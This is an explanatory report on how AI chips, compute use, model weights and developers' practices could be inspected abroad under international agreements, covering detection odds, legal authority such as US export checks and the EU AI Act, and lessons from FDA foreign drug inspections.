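# On-Site Inspection of AI Compute and Model Development Abroad

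## What would an inspector abroad have to verify?

On-site inspection means sending people to the place where a regulated activity happens to check it. Inspectors have visited nuclear plants and slaughterhouses for decades, but inspecting AI in another country is still mostly a proposal. Suppose countries A and B have agreed that nobody will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. If an official from country A visits a data center in country B and the site's manager tells her that no training run there exceeded the limit, she can't tell whether he is right by looking at the several thousand machines in front of her.

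A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The computers in an AI data center contain AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training is the long computation that produces a model. The developer feeds in data, and the chips repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until the model does its task well. These numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a file of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Running the finished model is called inference. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an inspector cannot tell which is happening by looking at the racks.

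Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training compute of that year's most powerful systems at about 10^25 FLOP. The compute used to train leading models doubles roughly every six months, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. At that pace, the figure would grow sixteenfold in two years. It is unclear where an agreement would set its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Four specify a cap on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

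Most of these proposals start from compute because chips are physical. Large collections of chips sit in large buildings, draw a lot of power and can be counted, whereas people can copy data and algorithms with almost no effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The model itself is much harder to inspect because current techniques for reading its inner workings are too weak for one party to prove much to another.

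### Four claims

The manager made one statement, but an inspector who works for a regulator might have to check any of four things:

1. how many AI chips are present
2. what those chips computed
3. where the resulting model weights are
4. how the developer built and tested the model

Counting chips is closest to what inspectors already do in other fields. Wasil and colleagues suggest that every AI chip carry a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the declared inventory while looking for signs of tampering. An accurate count sets an upper limit on how much the site could have computed in a given time. It doesn't show what the site did compute, and the operator may have chips in a room that inspectors aren't shown.

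To check the manager's claim about use, Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors read activity logs recorded by the chips and review the developer's training transcripts. These transcripts record a run's data, settings and saved intermediate weights, so someone can re-run parts of it. The researchers note that data center inspections probably could not detect a forbidden training run unless the chips kept such logs. The evasion they identify is doctoring the logs.

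Weights pose a different problem because they are only a file, which can be copied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2025) examines how to oversee every use of a given model. The most promising approach it identifies is to keep the model's weights in a small number of monitored locations, with security strong enough to withstand the developer's own staff. An inspector at one of those locations could confirm that a copy is where it should be, but it would be much harder to confirm that no other copy exists.

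Inspectors would have to check how the developer worked more at its offices than at the data center, which may be in a different country. Wasil and colleagues describe code review, checks on whether the company ran the tests and installed the safeguards it promised, and interviews in which staff can raise worries about safety or security. Inspectors would need to know how AI companies build models, so someone trained to count hardware may be of little use. A company could avoid the visit by moving the work to an organization that has never registered as an AI developer.

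One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A site can have an accurate chip count but a false usage log, or an accurate log for a model that nobody tested properly. What an inspector must verify depends on the rule. A cap on training compute requires checking the chip count and usage, a duty to run safety tests requires visiting the developer, and a restriction on who may hold a model requires checking the weights.

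### Who does the inspecting

A resident inspector is based at the site or elsewhere in the host country, either permanently or for long periods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would use in-person inspectors as part of continuous verification at declared sites, meaning sites that an operator or government has reported to the inspecting body. Its notes cite American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless federal meat inspectors are present. This is a fair precedent for constant government presence in a private business, but a weaker one for inspecting AI abroad, because the meat inspectors work in their own country and under its law.

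Visiting inspectors arrive on a schedule or with little or no notice. A treaty may also allow challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to any site it suspects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as usable today, but says they take a great deal of labor and leave sites unwatched between visits.

Inspectors can work for a national government or an international body, and nuclear arms control has used both. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks many countries as a third party (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). The IAEA also uses cameras and seals to cover the days when no inspector is present. In 2025, it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and verified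 more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

A regulator can also send a private auditor. Governments already rely on private firms for other kinds of checks, and the UN board mentions airlines that verify passenger lists and banks that verify identities to combat money laundering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale of AI auditing by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The top level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Whoever employs the inspector, she also needs a legal right to enter, which an official from country A does not have in another country by default.

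### The chain of detection

Suppose the manager is lying, and a run above the limit did take place. For the official to catch it, someone must know that the site exists, the host must grant access, the evidence must still be there on the day, and she must recognise it for what it is. Say that each of these has a probability of 0.8. Then the chance that all four hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

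The 0.8s are invented, since nobody has measured these odds for AI. But an inspection that depends on four steps can fail more often than it succeeds, even if each step works most of the time.

Multiplying the four figures is correct only if each 0.8 is the chance that a link holds *given that the earlier ones held*. If the figures are overall averages, the answer could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. It is 0.2 if the failures never coincide, because each link then fails in a different fifth of cases, and 0.8 if all the failures fall in the same cases. Failures probably cluster, because a host that reports its sites honestly is also likely to admit inspectors and keep its records, while a host that hides a site has a strong reason to wipe its logs. So 0.41 may be too low for the average country and too high for one that cheats, which is the case that matters most.

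Repeat visits make detection more likely. With the same numbers, and assuming that access, evidence and recognition each have an independent chance of success on every visit, three visits to a known site would catch the violation about 88% of the time. Since there is only an 80% chance that anyone knew of the site, the overall chance of detection is about 71%. More visits cannot raise it above 80%, because inspectors can only visit sites they know about.

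More is known about who owns the world's frontier AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, but had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would locate more.

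Inspectors can lose access even to known sites. According to the IAEA (2026), the agency stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict. In the period covered by its Director General's June report, it inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant but no other declared facility. A gap in inspections also damages the evidence. An IAEA report covered in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* describes a "loss of continuity of knowledge", which means roughly that inspectors can no longer connect what they find now with what they last counted. This problem seems worse for AI than for uranium, because a training run that ended last month leaves logs and files, most of them under the operator's control, and the chips have since been used for other work.

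There is less evidence that inspectors could recognize a violation than there is for any other step in verification. Wasil and colleagues say that inspectors of AI developers would need specialized expertise in the technology, and doctored logs are made to look genuine.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

So far the official has been checking something the manager told her. A working paper by Baker and colleagues, which has not been through formal peer review, bases its verification scheme on the difference between that task and checking whether anything was left out. Owners and users of large AI clusters declare what they have and what they do with it, and the verifier checks whether the declarations are both *correct* and *complete*.

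The operator in country B might declare one training run at half the agreed limit and say the chips spent the rest of the year on inference for customers. For the declaration to be correct, the run must have happened as described and must satisfy the rule, since an operator might honestly declare a forbidden run and hope nobody notices. For it to be complete, the chips in this building must not have done a second, undeclared run during the hours recorded as inference, and the operator must not have left out a cluster elsewhere. The official can make progress on the first three checks, but can't rule out another cluster by inspecting this building.

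Baker and colleagues conclude that a rational cheat picks the kind of violation least likely to be detected, so a verification system is about as good as its weakest part. This differs from the chain of 0.8s, which are multiplied because an inspector needs every one of them to hold, whereas a cheat needs only one way through. If inspectors would catch a false log nine times in ten and a hidden data center one time in ten, the chance of detection to plan around is one in ten. Baker and colleagues caution that a cheat might also spread small violations over several routes.

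Before the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq in 1991, its inspectors had concentrated in practice on the nuclear material that states declared. A timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021) records that the agency's board reaffirmed in 1995 that its agreements should verify both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations. The agency's annual conclusions now distinguish the two. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. In another 61 states that had accepted the same full set of inspection agreements, it could conclude this only for *declared* material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives similar figures for a year later, with 75 states receiving the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation.

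Koopmanschap and Barten think completeness is the part of AI verification most likely to fail. They put the rough limit for finding a site that nobody has tried to hide at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip from Nvidia), which draw about 10 megawatts. Cooling equipment for that load stands out on a satellite image. For a site a tenth of that size, it looks like the equipment on a hospital or a hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But with concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful. They judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But one scheme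 they propose involves installing special hardware in those data centers, and someone would have to find them first.

An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* argues that inspectors cannot deal effectively with completeness without a high degree of cooperation from the state. For AI, even full cooperation from country B might not be enough, because a developer can rent data center capacity in another jurisdiction, as the UN board points out.

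## Who can inspect AI sites in another country today, and by what right?

An official from country A can ask to visit a data center in country B, but she can't require it to let her in. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Entering a building against the owner's wishes, demanding records and seizing a machine are all exercises of state power, so a regulator who may do these things at home has no authority to do them abroad without such a rule.

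An invitation from the site's manager may not be enough to make a foreign inspection legal. Swiss law, for example, makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, even if the company agrees. A foreign inspector generally needs the host government's consent as well as the company's, though some governments consent simply by not objecting.

The most binding form of consent is a treaty. A state that joins one promises in advance to admit inspectors, and must require private companies on its territory to do the same. Nuclear inspections work this way, but no treaty yet gives anyone a right to inspect AI. Two governments can instead agree to inspections of particular sites or goods. Such an agreement is quicker to reach and easier to keep confidential, but easier to abandon.

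The other two routes depend on the company wanting something a government can withhold. A regulator can make inspection a condition of market access. The US Food and Drug Administration has no power to enter a drug factory abroad, but it can keep the factory's products out of the United States. Similarly, the threat of removing companies from American stock exchanges has opened foreign audit firms to inspectors. A government can also make inspection a condition of an export license, so that the buyer has to accept visits to get the goods.

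Export controls have gone furthest for AI, because so many AI chips depend on American technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), notes that US controls can apply to a chip throughout its life, including its use, storage and disposal, and can cover chips made entirely outside the United States. But these controls don't give the United States a right to enter the building where a chip is installed.

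### Export control officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, posts export control officers at American embassies and consulates. They are the closest thing to resident inspectors of AI hardware, though they also cover aircraft parts, machine tools and many other goods. On visits called end-use checks, they confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and that the buyer is using it as agreed.

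The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before the goods were shipped. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, in which someone visits the buyer after delivery. The report does not break down the total by product, so it gives no figure for AI chips or data centers.

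Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. The Bureau had only 11 of these officers and one analyst, in 10 locations, in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to its reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). A bill summary on Congress.wiki (2025) also gives 11 officers for 2025. The Bureau received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and began hiring more overseas officers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

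The most recent count is 25 officers, from Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, an article on the Bureau's budget request for fiscal 2027. The Bureau wants more than 65. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives the requested increase as 40 officers, which is consistent with these figures. The 25 may include posts the Bureau has funded but not yet filled.

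The long-standing posts include Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Frankfurt. Individual officers often cover several countries, and dozens of countries have no assigned officer, according to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). During the period the auditors studied, two agents based in the United States also traveled to countries outside the officers' areas.

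If 11 officers did 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, each did about 147 on average, or nearly three a week. Any officers who arrived during the year would bring the average down. Even so, that pace suits short visits, and counting the chips in a large data center would probably take longer.

#### How a check proceeds

Suppose an American company has shipped 500 servers full of AI chips to an operator in country B. According to the Office of Inspector General, a specialist first searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky transactions. If she picks this shipment, she asks the exporter for documents such as the license and its conditions, the invoice, and perhaps pictures of the product.

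She then notifies the host government, the company, or both. An officer works with the embassy and the host government to set a date, visits the site, tries to account for the servers and collects evidence. He writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

So operators know about these inspections in advance. The warning may not matter much for a simple count, since an operator who has sent 500 servers to another country can't easily get them back in a week. It matters more when inspectors are checking something the operator can delete.

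The host government's role varies by country. China has the most formal arrangement, a 2004 understanding between the US and Chinese commerce ministries. American requests go through the Chinese ministry, and its officials accompany the visits. A host with this role can delay a check without openly refusing it.

Checking how AI chips are used is harder than checking where they are. An officer can see whether a machine tool is making car parts, but he has to rely on the operator to tell or show him what a server is doing.

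### When a check fails

A check ends in one of three ratings. *Favorable* means the buyer is complying, and *unfavorable* means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone elsewhere. *Unverified* means the officer couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or restricted access, or because the officer couldn't find the business.

The auditors counted 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned the diversion of goods to Russia and Belarus. Of these, 544 were favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The Bureau cites the almost 20% that were not favorable as evidence that the checks work, but more than two-thirds of that group were checks that officers couldn't complete. Officers found clear signs of a violation in under 6% of the total. This rate is a poor measure of how common violations are, because specialists had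 chosen these cases as risky, using different methods. One looked at transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years.

An officer who is locked out cannot force entry, but the Bureau can make future trade harder for the company. Its specialists are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list, which brings closer scrutiny of license applications. They may also nominate it for the public Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy the Bureau could not confirm.

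These penalties often came late or not at all. Of the 94 unverified cases, 15 never reached the watch list and 23 took more than a year. Specialists added 19 only after the auditors asked about them. Only eight of the 94 led to a listing on the Unverified List. In one case, a company had not answered the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it.

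In October 2022, the Bureau announced a separate policy for host governments that block checks. If a government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, the Bureau may put that company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it may move the company to the Entity List, which is close to an export blacklist. That December, the Bureau took more than 20 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and moved several Russian companies to the Entity List because their government was still preventing checks. This suggests the threat can change a government's behavior when its companies still want American goods. A company that already has all the chips it needs for its data center has less to lose from being listed.

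The auditors also found poor record-keeping. They examined 157 checks in detail, and for 111 of them the Bureau's central system lacked supporting records. For seven, specialists could not find any documents, not even the trip report. The auditors concluded that the Bureau has no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

They also objected that officers check less than 1% of exported items each year. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied, fairly, that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. AI servers may also be easier to target for checks than the goods in this audit, since they are expensive and large numbers go to a few buildings. But the buyer on the invoice may be a front. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro to China through intermediary companies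 in Southeast Asia. The Bureau helped lead that investigation.

### The data center program of 2024

The Bureau's most direct attempt to obtain inspection rights over AI data centers began in October 2024, when it expanded its Validated End-User program to cover them. The program already let approved foreign companies receive certain American goods without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* sets out the terms of the expansion.

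The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would decide together on each application. They would consider whether the operator agreed to on-site compliance checks by US officials, as well as its customers, security plans and record on export rules. As a condition of approval, they could require the operator to admit inspectors to check whether it was meeting the other conditions. Those might include a ban on supplying computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern.

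The program also asked for the host government's consent, requiring an applicant's national government to assure the United States that the technology would be secure and used safely. This addressed both parts of the sovereignty problem, because the company accepted inspection in exchange for chips and its government had already taken part in the arrangement.

Every six months, an approved operator would have to report its inventory of controlled items, how it was using its compute, who its customers were, and what they were using the compute for. An inspector would therefore have arrived with a declaration to check, whereas in an ordinary end-use check she would mostly have the papers from one shipment. The reports covered two of the four inspection targets, the number of chips and their use. Approved operators could also move the chips within the country only to another of their own authorized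 sites.

These terms show what the Bureau was prepared to ask for, but they aren't evidence that an official ever inspected a data center under the program. The usefulness of an on-site check would also have depended on how well the inspector could test the operator's account of its compute, and the published terms did not explain how to do that. The program excluded China and other countries under US arms embargoes, so it would have operated mainly in friendly countries.

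The Bureau of Industry and Security abolished the program in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had never enforced, according to the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The interim rule also removed the export control on certain advanced models' weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

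The new rule does create other opportunities for inspection. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain American-linked buyers. The Bureau can attach conditions to these licenses. The government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls, which could make them more willing to admit officers.

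For now, though, much of the checking falls on the companies that sell the chips. Under the rule's provisions on remote access, an exporter must be able to show how a foreign data center screens its customers. Guidance from May 2025, described by Morgan Lewis, already advised exporters to examine more closely any data center with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A seller can learn a lot about a customer before a sale, but it also wants to make the sale, and it has no more right than the government to enter the data center afterwards.

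### Chip deals with the Gulf states

The United States reached agreements in May 2025 with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia that opened the way to large exports of AI chips. According to Mondaq, the deals include strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. The administration has publicly promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for licenses to the region. Neither description includes physical inspection, but the deals could still contain inspection terms, for example in an unpublished annex.

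The UAE can now get advanced chips more easily. On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive them without individual licenses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The November rule imposed a license requirement on the UAE but kept an exception for transactions involving only approved entities.

The Bureau can still run an end-use check on a buyer who needs no license, since its specialists may select both licensed and unlicensed transactions. It does lose the chance to review each shipment and to write a right of entry into each license. It could instead have made inspection a condition of the approval itself, but the July announcement does not mention such a condition.

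### Chip sales to China

The conditions for China are public and more detailed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets them out. Since January 15, 2026, the Bureau has reviewed applications to sell chips of roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming denial as it did before.

The physical examination takes place in the United States, before the chips are exported. An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the deal. It has no part in checking where the chips end up.

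The exporter supplies certifications and documents for everything after delivery. It must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and the buyer's procedures for screening customers, and list intended remote users in China and seven other places. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military use. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission. The license terms therefore concern the chips, their use and the weights, which are three of the four targets.

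None of the terms requires the buyer to admit an American inspector. The Bureau does commit to routinely confirming relevant parts of the certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate". Those methods could include an end-use check, but that would still need Chinese consent.

The certifications have some value. Morgan Lewis warns exporters in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that a customer's signed assurance will not protect them if other facts point to a violation. An exporter therefore has a legal reason to ask awkward questions. But it must rely on its customer for most of the answers, and checking that the hardware is still in place would not reveal a transfer of model weights.

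### The European Commission

The European Union bases its authority on market access. Its AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, which gives the Commission a contact there, though some open-source models are exempt.

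The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Its AI Office does the supervising. Three articles of the Act contain most of what it can do:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code.
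- Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

None of these articles lets officials enter premises. This looks like a choice by the legislators, since EU law lets Commission officials enter business premises in competition cases and inspect the premises of very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

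The evaluation power is still strong, because officials in Brussels could test a model trained in California without travelling there. But before the Commission can evaluate a model for compliance, it must find that the information it requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

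The Commission sent requests for information in August 2026. These requests can cover much of what an inspector would want to see. The technical documentation must include the computing resources and time used for training, and information about how the developer designed and tested the model. For models that pose systemic risk, the provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, so the Commission can ask how the provider secures the weights.

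A provider that refuses a request, gives misleading answers or denies access to the model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This threat gives the EU leverage over companies that earn money in Europe, but much less over developers with no European business. A model trained abroad and never placed on the EU market is largely beyond the EU's reach.

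The position is different for AI *systems*, the finished products built on top of models. Article 75, as adopted in 2024, gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems made by the same company as the underlying model. Under EU product law, those powers include unannounced on-site inspections and entry to business premises. They might get officials into a company's office in Dublin, but not into its headquarters in San Francisco, where American sovereignty is again the obstacle.

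### What the existing rights cover

American officers can lawfully count AI chips abroad if the host government and the operator agree and US export rules cover the chips. The US government interprets those rules broadly enough to cover some chips designed in China, but China seems very unlikely to let American officers count them.

The right to check what the chips computed is much weaker. An officer may ask whether the buyer is following the export terms and read any records the operator agrees to show. The Commission can go further and demand training records from a provider under threat of a fine, but it would be relying on what the provider itself recorded.

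No foreign official currently has a right to enter a site and look for model weights. The terms for chip sales to China restrict some transfers of weights, and the AI Act requires security for the most capable models, but under both, the regulator depends on what companies report.

The Commission has the strongest right to examine how a foreign developer built and tested a model, since it can request documents and run its own tests. But it cannot visit the developer's offices abroad or require staff to be interviewed there. Different authorities hold the rights to visit chips and to demand training records, so no foreign inspector can insist on comparing a developer's records with the machines that supposedly did the training.

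## Do drug and audit regulators find more when they work abroad?

There is no track record of inspecting AI data centers abroad, but two American regulators have long experience in other fields. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects foreign drug factories, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Their experience suggests that firms behave better when regulators can inspect them, and that surprise inspections probably help. It is much less clear that inspectors find more because they live in the country. The FDA began opening offices abroad in 2008, and in May 2024 it was still working out how to measure what they contribute.

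### The FDA's offices in India and China

The FDA inspects drug factories because tests at the border can't reliably show whether a manufacturer followed the rules. Its inspection list in January 2024 had 4,743 establishments, of which 2,763 were outside the United States. Nearly 40% of those foreign establishments were in India and China. These figures come from *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

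Because the FDA can't enter a foreign factory without the company's permission, it relies on the import alert, a notice that FDA staff at the border may detain the factory's drugs. Since 2012, American law has also treated a drug as adulterated if its maker refuses or limits an inspection. A company that sells to Americans therefore has a strong reason to allow inspections, though some resist lesser requests. RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* describes warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients that would not hand over records.

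Three groups of FDA investigators inspect drug factories abroad. Resident inspectors are posted to the agency's India and China offices. The other two groups fly in from the United States, one from a general pool that mostly inspects American factories and the other a small "foreign cadre" that only inspects abroad. Denigan-Macauley (2019), in *Drug Safety*, gave Congress figures for all three.

| Investigators | Usual notice to the factory | Foreign inspections expected per person per year | Involved in this share of foreign drug inspections, fiscal 2018 |
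|---|---|---|---|
| General pool | about 12 weeks | 3 to 12, depending on experience and funding | 76% |
| Foreign cadre | about 12 weeks | 16 to 18 | 15% |
| India and China offices | 0 to 5 days | 15 | 7% |

The foreign offices' share rose to about 11% in 2019. The FDA doesn't expect an inspector who lives abroad to do more inspections than a cadre member who flies in, so the case for posting inspectors abroad depends on their doing better inspections.

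In June 2024, four of the seven investigator posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant. That left five investigators for the two countries' 1,079 establishments. At 15 inspections each a year, they would need more than 14 years to visit every establishment once. Investigators visiting from the United States do most of the inspections, so factories don't wait that long, but five resident investigators can't have much effect on a drug industry of that size.

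Full-time resident investigators also stay only two years. One investigator in the China office told GAO that it had taken nearly two years to get there after the FDA accepted the application. The FDA has also closed offices near the factories. According to RAPS, it shut its offices in Guangzhou and Shanghai in 2014 and in Mumbai in 2016, leaving one office in each country's capital.

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2016) found that the FDA had never assessed what its foreign offices contributed to drug safety. The agency measured their performance in two ways. It checked whether each investigator made 15 inspections of medical products a year, but these could all be of medical devices. It also set a target of 25 "collaborative actions", which included work by offices in the United States and didn't have to concern drugs.

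The FDA planned to assess the offices properly in fiscal 2019 (Mulero 2019, *GAO Identifies Gaps in FDA's Office of International Programs*). GAO lists its recommendation as only partially addressed, and the latest FDA response it records dates from May 2024. By then, the FDA had begun to measure how much the offices helped it follow up on factories with earlier deficiencies, but had not finalized its other measures. After about 16 years, there was still no good estimate of what the resident inspectors added.

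### Why counting faults can mislead

The obvious way to estimate it is to compare how often residents and visitors find something wrong. Suppose a share *v* of the inspected factories have a serious fault, and inspectors notice such a fault with probability *d*. Leaving aside false alarms, the share of inspections that report a serious fault is

f = v × d

The share of inspections that report a serious fault can't show on its own whether inspection works, because better detection raises it and deterrence lowers it. In a hypothetical example, 40% of factories have a serious fault and visiting inspectors catch half of them, so 20% of inspections report one. The regulator then posts resident inspectors, who catch 80% of serious faults. Factory owners respond by cleaning up, and only 25% of factories still have a serious fault. The residents also report one in 20% of inspections (0.25 × 0.8),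 even though both detection and the factories have improved.

The choice of factories also affects the rate. The FDA paused most inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In fiscal 2021, 30% of its inspections ended in "official action indicated", its most serious classification, compared with 13% in fiscal 2019. But the FDA made only 365 inspections in fiscal 2021, down from 1,671 in fiscal 2019, and it concentrated on urgent cases. For-cause inspections, which follow a complaint or another sign of trouble, outnumbered routine ones. The number of serious cases fell from roughly 220 to 110. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that factories in general had deteriorated, though some may have. By fiscal 2023, when routine inspections were again the most common type, the rate was close to its old level.

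Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In May 2025, when the FDA announced more surprise visits abroad, it said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign sites had advance warning. That statement covered about 15,000 inspections a year of food, drugs and other products, and the mix of products may differ between foreign and domestic sites. For drugs alone, Denigan-Macauley reported a much smaller gap, with deficiencies of some kind in 64% of foreign inspections and 59% of domestic ones from fiscal 2012 through 2018. Her figures include minor faults, so both statements could be true, but neither compares similar factories.

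The first visits of a new inspection program are also unusual, which makes their results harder to interpret. In 2016, the FDA had no record of ever inspecting almost 1,000 of about 3,000 foreign drug establishments. A factory that has never been inspected has had no chance to correct what an inspector would object to, so early visits might find many problems. They also reveal errors in the regulator's list of sites. About 40% of the previously uninspected sites assigned to the China office in fiscal 2017 and 2018 turned out not to be subject to inspection, for example because they did not make drugs for the American market. Visits to these sites improve the list but provide no information about drug quality.

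The recorded result depends on reviewers as well as on what the inspector found. Some investigators complained to GAO that reviewers in the United States had downgraded their most serious classifications. If reviewers became more lenient, the finding rate would fall even if the factories and inspectors stayed the same.

A fair test would send resident and visiting inspectors to similar factories chosen at random, with the same advance notice, team size and interpreters. The FDA has designed two pilot programs to improve its foreign inspections, one on advance notice and the other on interpreters, but neither compares resident and visiting inspectors.

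### Does surprise find more?

Inspectors based in the host country can arrive at short notice. Investigators in the FDA's India office could give 30 minutes' notice of a visit, while those travelling from the United States generally gave about 12 weeks. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, attributes the long notice partly to the need to arrange travel, visas and access to facilities. A visa application may also alert the host government that an inspector is coming.

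Of the 18 investigators GAO interviewed for the 2019 testimony, 14 saw disadvantages in giving foreign factories notice, and 12 generally preferred to arrive unannounced. A factory with 12 weeks' warning can clean up and write new operating procedures. But some investigators said they could still find serious problems on an announced visit, because time stamps show when electronic records were created, changed or deleted. Three investigators also saw advantages in giving notice, such as allowing a factory time to assemble the right documents and staff before the FDA approves a new drug.

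This is expert opinion, though a widely quoted statistic seems to support it. During an earlier FDA trial of short-notice and unannounced visits in India, usually dated 2013 to 2015, the share of inspections with the most serious classification reportedly rose by almost 60%. The figure appears to come from journalist Katherine Eban's book *Bottle of Lies* (2019). It is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% of inspections to 16%, or from 30% to 48%. The FDA was also pursuing evidence at the time that some Indian companies had falsified data, so investigators may have chosen worse factories and known better where to look.

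It would also be hard to check. FDA officials told GAO in 2019 that they did not know how often foreign drug inspections were unannounced, because the agency's database had no field for it. One investigator said there were no data to judge whether unannounced visits worked better. The 60% figure may well reflect a real effect of surprise, but I wouldn't put much weight on its size.

#### The pilot that began in 2022

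The FDA started a more careful trial in India in March 2022 and later extended it to China. It plans about 250 unannounced inspections (72 hours' notice or less) and about 250 preannounced ones (at least eight weeks' notice) across the two countries. The FDA is recording what investigators observe, the time and money each inspection takes, and the investigators' views.

The trial can partly separate the effect of surprise from the effect of living abroad, because the FDA expected members of the foreign cadre, who live in the United States, to make most of the unannounced visits. If they find more on unannounced visits than on announced ones, inspectors don't have to live abroad to benefit from surprise.

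Team size complicates the comparison. For safety reasons, two investigators make each unannounced visit in the pilot, while investigators worked alone on 77% of foreign inspections between fiscal 2012 and 2018. If most preannounced visits in the pilot use one investigator, a higher finding rate on unannounced visits might come from having a second investigator.

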